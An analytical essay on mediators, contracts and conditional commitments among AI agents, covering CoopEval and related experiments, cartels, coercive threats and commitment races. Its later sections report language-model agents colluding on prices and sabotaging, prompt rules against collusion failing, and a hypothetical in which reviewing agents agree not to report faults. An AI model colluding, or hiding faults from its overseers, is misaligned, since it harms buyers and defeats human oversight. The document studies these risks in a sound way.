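The agents might try to skip the signing stage by each promising payments independently. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that this can fail even if every promise is binding and everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. In their example, each of two players can contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth another 3. Each player nets 2 if both contribute. If only one does, the contributor nets −1 and the other player nets 4.

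Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2.5 if it alone fails to contribute. A free rider would then end up with 1.5, so both players would contribute. But player 1 can do better by promising only 1.1 instead of 2.5. Player 2 is still bound by its own promise, so if player 1 contributes, player 2 gets 2 by contributing and 1.5 by not contributing. If player 1 does not contribute, player 2 gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 otherwise. Player 2 therefore contributes in either case, and player 1 nets 2.9 by not contributing.

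Different promises would not help. If player 1 can predict what player 2 will promise, it can cancel any payment by promising the same amount back, and add its offer of 1.1. Either player can secure 2.9 this way, but they get only 4 in total if both contribute.

Now suppose the same payment of 2.5 is part of one contract that takes effect only if both players sign. Player 1 can't remove its own half of the contract. If it refuses to sign, it gets 0, and if it signs and then free-rides, it owes 2.5. It can't get more than 2 by making any further offer.

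Jackson and Wilkie find that outcomes come closer to efficiency with three or more players, so the example does not prove that separate promises would fail among ten agents. Where such promises do fail, Jackson and Wilkie expect people to create other institutions, such as bonds and third-party adjudication.

### How language models handle both devices

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let language models design and choose their own mediators and contracts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels such as "A0". Every combination of models played every game three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

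The models played four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they match, each gets that number. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which leads both down to 2.
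- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more with a second, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but the second player gets 20 by keeping the returns from a full investment.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep or contribute one unit, and every contributed unit returns 0.5 to each of them.

In the mediation condition, each model proposed a mediator, which was a plan that specified one action for each possible number of delegating players. The models then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and a random draw settled ties for first place. Each model then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or act for itself. There was no minimum number of delegating players unless the plan set one.

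Each proposed contract set a payment for every action. A player who took that action would either receive the payment from the other players or pay it to them, split equally among them. After the same kind of vote, each model decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if every player signed. Tewolde and colleagues had the models vote to select one proposal because they would otherwise have struggled to coordinate among several similar ones.

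In theory, mediators and contracts can both support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the models still had to draft a good proposal, recognise it and act on it.

The table puts the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation.

| Game | Players | No mechanism | Mediation | Contracts |
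|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 2 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Public goods game | 3 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, all the newer models defected nearly every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated often. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised the average to 0.59, but playing with changing partners while seeing their records raised it to 0.32 at most.

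The models started cooperating without becoming more generous. Their written reasoning most often referred to their own payoffs and to equilibrium play, as expected if the devices work as intended.

### Where the weaker models went wrong

Mediation did much worse in the three-player game than in the others. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and under an all-or-nothing plan, cooperation fails if even one player doesn't delegate. If two of the six models never delegated and the other four always did, all players would delegate in 44 percent of randomly drawn pairs, 30 percent of trios and under 2 percent of groups of ten.

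| Model | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice and still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Contracts were probably easier for the weaker models because the payments made the best action obvious. But in a separate stag hunt, contracts were the only mechanism that did not help GPT-4o or Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

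A score above 1 is possible under contracts because one player's loss can be another's gain. Claude's average is low because of the public goods game, where it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if every player had defected. Its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the mediators the models proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was lower in the other two games, mainly because GPT-4o and one other model in each game usually proposed mediators that failed this test. For example, a mediator that cooperates even when only one player delegates lets the other player exploit the one who delegated. The proposed contracts made cooperation weakly dominant 94 percent of the time in the public goods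 game and 81 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, all the models except Claude succeeded only 50 to 67 percent of the time.

One good proposal is enough if the vote selects it. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval in 70 to 90 percent of cases. Players then signed the winning contract at an even higher rate.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. Over 1,000 steps, the average without a mechanism fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative GPT-4o disappeared. With mediation or contracts, it rose to almost 1, and even with repeated play it reached 0.99. The simulation shows that models that use these devices well earn more, but this does not help a group that has to include whichever agents its members own.

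Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those tested. If mistakes were the main problem, newer models should come closer to full cooperation once a mechanism is in place, but the results give no reason to expect them to cooperate without one. Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism. A different way of choosing the mediator or displaying a player's record could change the ranking.

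### Agents that learn to contract

The agents in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments were neural networks that learned by trial and error, like those in the climate negotiation. In each game, one agent proposed a contract, and any other agent could veto it. The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents.

They prove that if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible gives the group its largest possible total payoff. This result is stronger than CoopEval's, which leaves universal defection as an equilibrium. But the proposer takes the whole gain. In the ten-agent game, it could charge each of the other nine 2 for a contract that makes everyone contribute. Those nine would be no worse off than without an agreement, and the proposer would get 20. The proof fails if two or more agents can make proposals,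 because one agent may then act to improve its bargaining position for the next proposal. Capping the payments would be fairer, but it could rule out some of the best agreements.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learning agents reached the best joint outcome in all three group sizes. They had more difficulty in more complicated games such as Cleanup, where agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. The contract in Cleanup pays an agent for each piece of waste it removes. Ordinary training fell short with four and eight agents, so Christoffersen and colleagues first trained the agents to play under randomly chosen contracts, and only then to propose and accept contracts. This restored high payoffs.

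To help the agents explore, the second stage of training also relaxed the unanimity rule by counting the answers of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. If untrained agents each accept at random half the time, two of them will both accept in 25 percent of attempts, but all seven agents besides the proposer in a group of eight will accept in less than 1 percent. The results for eight agents therefore don't show that agents can learn from scratch to reach unanimous agreement.

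Zhu and colleagues trained agents under a full unanimity rule. They mostly tested pairs, but their public goods game also had groups of three, five and ten. The agents agreed on a plan more than 99 percent of the time at every group size, and total payoffs were high. For these groups, the researchers used a version of the training method that penalised an agent for proposals that left any member worse off than if it had acted independently. Agents with different owners might not all be trained this way.

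An agreement rate of 99 percent does not mean that everyone contributes. With ten agents in this game, each contributed unit returns 0.15 to every agent, so a plan with seven contributors and three free riders still leaves everyone better off than if no one contributed. Zhu and colleagues report that most but not all agents learned to propose contributing.

They also tried Christoffersen and colleagues' method on the same Prisoner's Dilemma, and it ended in mutual defection. They attribute this to the lack of a hand-designed set of contracts. In the original experiments, the designers had already decided that contracts would penalize defectors, so the agents only had to learn the size of the penalty.

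Zhu and colleagues' agents could commit to several moves at once, which let them cooperate even when no single round could benefit both. In one game, a player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2, and any round that helps one player hurts the other. Pairs of agents learned to commit to taking turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round.

### What a contract leaves out

A contract can tie payments only to what someone can observe. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit with five language models in two-player games. Each player chose whether to cooperate or defect, and also secretly chose high or low effort. The models negotiated a contract in ordinary language and ratified it by majority vote. In one condition, another AI agent turned the text into a program that enforced it.

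Some models had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some had instructions to maximise the group's, and some had neither instruction. The table shows the efficiency of the joint outcome, out of 100, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort.

| Instructions | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Neither | 9 | 89 | 87 |
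| Maximise the group's payoff | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Under the enforced contract, selfish models mostly cooperated in the part of the game the contract covered and saved effort in the part it didn't. Without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial models shrank to 16 points and was no longer statistically significant. Similarly, a contract that counted requests to the rate-limited service would leave agents free to make each request larger.

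Models without special instructions did about as well with an unenforced contract as with an enforced one. They seem to have treated the agreement itself as a reason to cooperate. When an owner tells an agent to look after only its own payoff, most of that effect disappears and enforcement becomes more important.

Huang and colleagues also present a theorem that no mechanism can close the gap, but it follows almost immediately from the assumption that in some situations no efficient outcome is an equilibrium under any available mechanism. The experiments are better evidence that hidden actions matter in practice.

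Huang and colleagues ran a longer test in a fishing commons, where agents shared a pond and the fish population regrew each month. Its six settings appear to range from no prosocial agents to five. Enforced contracts did not increase the total catch, because the models set their limits too low and revised them in only 12 percent of the rounds in which the contract was inefficient. Selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 28 percent of rounds. Prosocial agents caught more overall and sustained the fish population longer, but Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can still cause a collapse.

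A majority vote removes the individual veto in the fishing commons, although in the two-player games a majority means both players.

### From three agents to larger groups

The experiments differ in both how many agents they tested and how many had to agree.

| Study | Device | Who must accept | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Mediator | Depends on the plan | 2 or 3 |
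| Tewolde and colleagues | Payments | Everyone | 2 or 3 |
| Christoffersen and colleagues | Payments | Everyone, but only two were counted in part of training | 2, 4 or 8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Joint plan | Everyone | 2, 3, 5 or 10 |
| Huang and colleagues | Fines, payments and limits | A majority | 2, and apparently 5 in the commons |

The language models therefore faced a unanimity rule only in pairs and trios. Zhu and colleagues' groups of ten are better evidence on the effect of group size, but those agents trained together on the same game many times and could adapt to one another. Agents that have different owners and meet only once would not have that chance.

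CoopEval's public goods game also avoids the main threat to a unanimity rule, which is that a player may refuse in the hope that the others will cooperate without it. Each contributed unit returns 0.5 to each of the three players, so if one refuses, the other two only break even by contributing and have no reason to form a smaller group. In Zhu and colleagues' ten-agent game, nine agents could still net 1.7 each after one refused, but the rules gave them no second plan to sign.

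In all of CoopEval's games, the payoffs were also either the same for every player or set out in the rules. The models had no private values to hide, so the experiment does not test Mailath and Postlewaite's reason for expecting large groups to fail.

Larger groups should find it easier to produce a workable contract. If each agent drafts one 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, a group of three produces at least one in 94 percent of attempts, and a group of ten almost always does. But every agent still has to sign the contract, and if each independently does so 98 percent of the time, all of a hundred agents sign in only 13 percent of attempts. Better drafting raises that figure only if it makes the agents more likely to sign.

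## Commitments that harm outsiders or serve as threats

In all these experiments, a contract could help or hurt only the players. Outside the laboratory, an agreement can also affect people who never signed it. If the ten agents were sellers, and contributing meant holding back goods to raise the price, the Thursday text would bind them to a cartel.

### Three firms that cut output together

Jobst Heitzig's *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* includes a cartel among its examples. Firms that sell the same product can each cut output, and Heitzig treats a cut as a contribution to a "public" good among the firms, or more exactly a club good, because only the firms benefit. In the three-firm version, the price is 4 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. In the table below, the buyers' gain is what the product is worth to them minus what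 they pay.

| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compete | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.56 | 2.53 |
| All cut output | 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Two cut, the third expands | 0.5, 0.5 and 1 | 2.00 | 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00 | 2.00 |

The firms face the same dilemma as the ten agents, and the same device solves it. Each firm promises to cut its output to 0.5 if the other two do, and to produce 0.75 otherwise. These promises form a strong equilibrium with Heitzig's conditional commitment functions. Together the firms gain 0.56, while the buyers lose 1.41, two and a half times as much.

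The firms' threat to call off the agreement is also more credible than the ten agents' threat. Nine agents would still gain by contributing without the tenth. But if two firms cut output without the third, the third would expand and take their customers. The two would then earn less than under ordinary competition, so they would abandon the cartel even if no device forced them to.

Shops can reach a similar result by advertising. A promise to match any competitor's price is a conditional commitment, and Kalai and colleagues note that when all sellers make it, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy. Undercutting no longer wins customers, because the other shops' prices fall too. Pricing software can commit a seller in much the same way. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) points out that sellers change their algorithms less often than the algorithms change prices, so each algorithm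 temporarily commits its owner to a way of responding. In the paper's model, some collusion is inevitable.

### What separates a cartel from legitimate cooperation

The cartel's buyers never consented to it, whereas everyone affected by the Thursday text has signed it if the ten agents are the only users of their service. But requiring consent from everyone affected would forbid too much. A new shop takes customers from an old one without asking, and a fishing agreement that lets stocks recover may raise the price of fish for a year. If every affected person had to sign, each could also demand payment for signing, and large agreements would fail for the same reasons that large groups already fail.

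Another possible test is total welfare, including that of outsiders. The cartel fails it, since the buyers lose more than the firms gain. The firms cut output by 0.75 units in all, which leaves them and the buyers worse off by a combined 0.84. If making each unit caused more than 1.125 worth of pollution damage to other people, the cut would raise total welfare and the same contract would pass. In the ten-agent game, each contributed unit brings the group a net gain of 2, so contributing lowers total welfare if it harms outsiders by more than 2 per unit. Someone has to estimate that harm, and the members may have both the best data and a reason to understate it. The test would also allow the ten agents to gain 20 by taking 15 from outsiders without compensation.

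A group could show good faith by opening its agreement to inspection. Secrecy is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but public agreements can also do harm. Shops advertise price-matching promises in newspapers, for example, and those promises can keep prices high. The closest thing to a test for telling a cartel from legitimate cooperation is whether the agreement raises total welfare, counting outsiders as well as members, and openness helps outsiders check this.

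Regulators face this question about AI companies themselves. A joint promise to withhold a product until it passes safety tests would restrict supply, as a cartel does, but it might protect the public. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a top US official said enforcers need to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether these are a problem.

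### When the fallback is a punishment

"We all cooperate if you do" and "we all punish you unless you pay" have the same logical form, since each specifies how a group will respond to each choice another agent might make. They differ in what the group does if that agent refuses.

Suppose each of nine agents can spend 0.1 to flood agent 10 with traffic that costs it 0.3. The nine bind themselves to do this on Friday unless agent 10 pays them 2.5 by noon on Thursday. The table compares agent 10's payoffs with those under the Thursday text.

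| | Agent 10 accepts | Agent 10 refuses | Nobody commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | −2.5 | −2.7 | 0 |

Agent 10 does better by accepting in both cases. But if it refuses to sign the Thursday text, it is no worse off than if nobody had proposed it, whereas the threat leaves it at least 2.5 worse off whatever it does. A *neutral-fallback test* separates the two cases by classifying a commitment as coercive if refusing would leave an agent worse off than if nobody had made the commitment.

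Heitzig's mechanism passes the test because its fallback is ordinary play. The harsher fallback that Kalai and colleagues use makes no difference in the original ten-agent game, where the worst the others can do to a refuser is keep their units. If the agents can flood one another, the others can force agent 10's payoff down to −2.7 instead of 0, and outcomes in which agent 10 pays the others become possible equilibria.

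Some punishments pass the test. Suppose the nine agents contribute regardless of what agent 10 does, and flood it only if it free-rides. Agent 10 then gets 2 if it contributes. If it free-rides, it gains 2.7 from the others' contributions and loses 2.7 to the flooding, which leaves it with 0, as under the Thursday text.

Threats may be harder to make credible than offers. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that many ways of verifying a commitment need some effort from the other side, such as inspecting a program or helping to pay for an arbitrator. An agent has a reason to verify a promising offer, but little reason to help someone prove that a threat is real. A simple automatic device whose workings are obvious from the outside doesn't need this help. Such a device can carry out a destructive threat, though it may be too crude for a complicated trade. It can also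 go off by mistake, and weather anomalies have contributed to near-launches of nuclear weapons.

A pricing algorithm can coerce a rival without anyone stating a threat. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a firm that commits to an algorithm and can change its price faster than its rival. If the rival charges less than a target price, the algorithm undercuts it. The rival therefore raises its price, even if it cares only about its current profit. The faster firm can earn more than its share of a cartel's profits, and buyers can end up worse off than under a cartel. The rival doesn't need to know about the algorithm. If it learns only from its own prices and profits, it finds that lowering its price brings in few extra customers, and concludes that it should charge more.

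### Two commitments that cannot both hold

The first agent to commit can take most of the gain, as agent 1 did with the side contract that left it with 19.1 of the total 20. Suppose agent 2 can also demand 1.9 from each of the others. If it learns of agent 1's commitment first, it does best to pay agent 1 and keep 0.1. But if both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, each of the remaining eight would have to pay 3.8 for an agreement worth 2 to it, so the agreement fails and all ten get 0.

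If neither makes a demand, each gets 2. An agent that cannot see the other's choice should commit unless it is more than 99.4 percent sure that the other has committed. If both randomise with the same equilibrium probability, they commit at the same time in 98.8 percent of cases, and each expects about 0.1.

Daniel Kokotajlo calls this kind of contest a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. Agents that consider only the consequences of their actions give in to commitments they have already learned about, so each wants to bind itself before it learns of the others' commitments, even though that means committing before it has thought things through. The outcome depends on who learns of whose commitment, and this order may differ from the order in which the agents committed.

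Agents that commit only to resist bullying can run into the same problem. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each promise to punish unreasonable demands, but use different formulas for a fair division. Suppose they have to share 10 hours of computing time, and agent A can use only 5. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives A 5 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so A receives 3.3 hours and B 6.7. If A insists on the first formula and B on the second, they demand 11.7 hours between them, and each considers the other's demand unreasonable.

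Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligent AI could avoid them, but its author soon added a note about a potentially fatal flaw. The author then argued that the solution might still keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

Requiring unanimity makes incompatible demands more damaging. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, study players who divide a fixed sum. Before each round, players can declare the smallest share they will accept, and each declaration becomes binding with a certain probability. Under unanimity there is always an equilibrium in which every player makes the most aggressive demand and hopes that the others' declarations fail to bind. They then reach a deal only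 if at most one declaration binds. If each declaration binds half the time, the chance of a deal in any round is 50 percent with three players and about 1 percent with ten.

Requiring the consent of all but one player eliminates the delay in their model. A player who demands too much risks exclusion from the deal, so the players compete to demand less. An excluded player there gets nothing, but an agent left out of the ten-agent agreement gets 2.7 as a free rider. This rule would therefore work for the ten agents only if they could deny outsiders the agreement's benefits.

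### Evidence that AI agents collude

AI agents can keep prices high without binding commitments. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes several experiments in which agents built on language models coordinated without being told to. Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that in one simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". Knudsen (2026) reports in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that an Anthropic experiment on agents' ability to cooperate also led to price coordination and sabotage.

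Telling agents not to collude does not reliably stop them. In a test described in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents told to maximise profit charged 1.67 on average, when the competitive price was 1.47 and the perfectly collusive price was 1.93. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price to 1.90, although profits fell. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule against collusion worked when the researchers enforced it but was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt. According to the survey, reading the agents' written reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

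Collusion without a binding agreement can be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that three patient agents raised prices 36 percent above the competitive benchmark, but five raised them only 3 percent. Pairing language models with a different kind of learning agent ended the coordination entirely. This fragility protects buyers, and a unanimity-conditioned commitment could weaken that protection because it would stop sellers from gaining by undercutting one another.

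Collusion could also undermine the supervision of AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that many approaches to building safe AI rely on systems not cooperating. Ten agents that review one another's work, for example, could agree not to report faults, with the agreement taking effect only if all ten sign. In December 2026 Natalie Harsdorf, who heads Austria's competition authority, warned of new dangers to competition and pointed to the United States, where price-fixing by AI agents or algorithms is already an issue, according to trend's *Neue Gefahr* (2026).

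Abandoning research on commitment devices would leave fewer ways to help agents that would otherwise waste a shared resource, and it would not prevent the collusion that already happens without these devices. Tewolde and colleagues note that prompting or training agents to be more prosocial works only if users or developers choose to do it, whereas mediators and contracts can work even among selfish agents.

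There is also a more general argument for making all agents better at cooperating. Cooperation benefits those who take part, and as more parties learn to cooperate, fewer people are left out. Some gains in the ability to threaten may also cancel out if everyone has them. The argument is weakest in markets, where three firms can organise far more easily than thousands of buyers.

### Limits on what a group may sign

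The operator of a ledger or mediator could require every agreement to have public terms, so that outsiders could object and regulators could look for cartels. But when a pricing rule is public, rivals also learn how it will respond to them, which can make a threat more effective. In Brown and MacKay's main model, the rival knows exactly how the algorithm will punish it. Filing the terms with a regulator instead would keep them from competitors, but the agents' owners would have to trust the regulator with their plans.

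A rule requiring a neutral fallback would prohibit the threat to flood agent 10. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests building a similar non-aggression principle into a shared system for verifying commitments. However, it is hard to decide what counts as ordinary play. Suppose nine agents have contributed for years while agent 10 has collected 2.7 each time, and they now threaten to stop unless it signs. Compared with nobody contributing, agent 10 loses nothing by refusing, but compared with last year it loses 2.7. If recent behavior sets the baseline, an extortionist could also start flooding the service on Monday and offer to stop on Tuesday for a fee.

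Even with an agreed baseline, a neutral fallback protects only those asked to sign. The three-firm cartel passes the neutral-fallback test because its fallback is ordinary competition. Sellers may also be able to keep prices high without threats. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), one seller uses a learning algorithm that leaves it with no regret about having charged one price rather than another. A second seller can respond with a fixed random mix of prices. Neither seller punishes the other, and each uses the best pricing method given the other's, yet prices stay above the competitive level.

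A representative could act for affected outsiders. If the representative has a veto, it can hold out for money like any other required signer. If it can only make offers, the buyers in the three-firm example could pay the firms slightly more than 0.56 not to form the cartel, and avoid a loss of 1.41. But that would reward firms for planning cartels. An independent regulator could decide instead, though it would need to know the costs to outsiders. It would also have to approve standard terms in advance to keep up with agents that sign contracts within seconds.

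When agents propose incompatible commitments, a compulsory waiting period could give them time to see one another's terms and withdraw before the commitments become binding. But this might only move the race to commit first to the end of the period, when each agent would want to be the first to show that it will not withdraw.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions. Testing an agent alone would reveal little, because whether it colludes depends on how many other sellers there are and what kind of agents they use.
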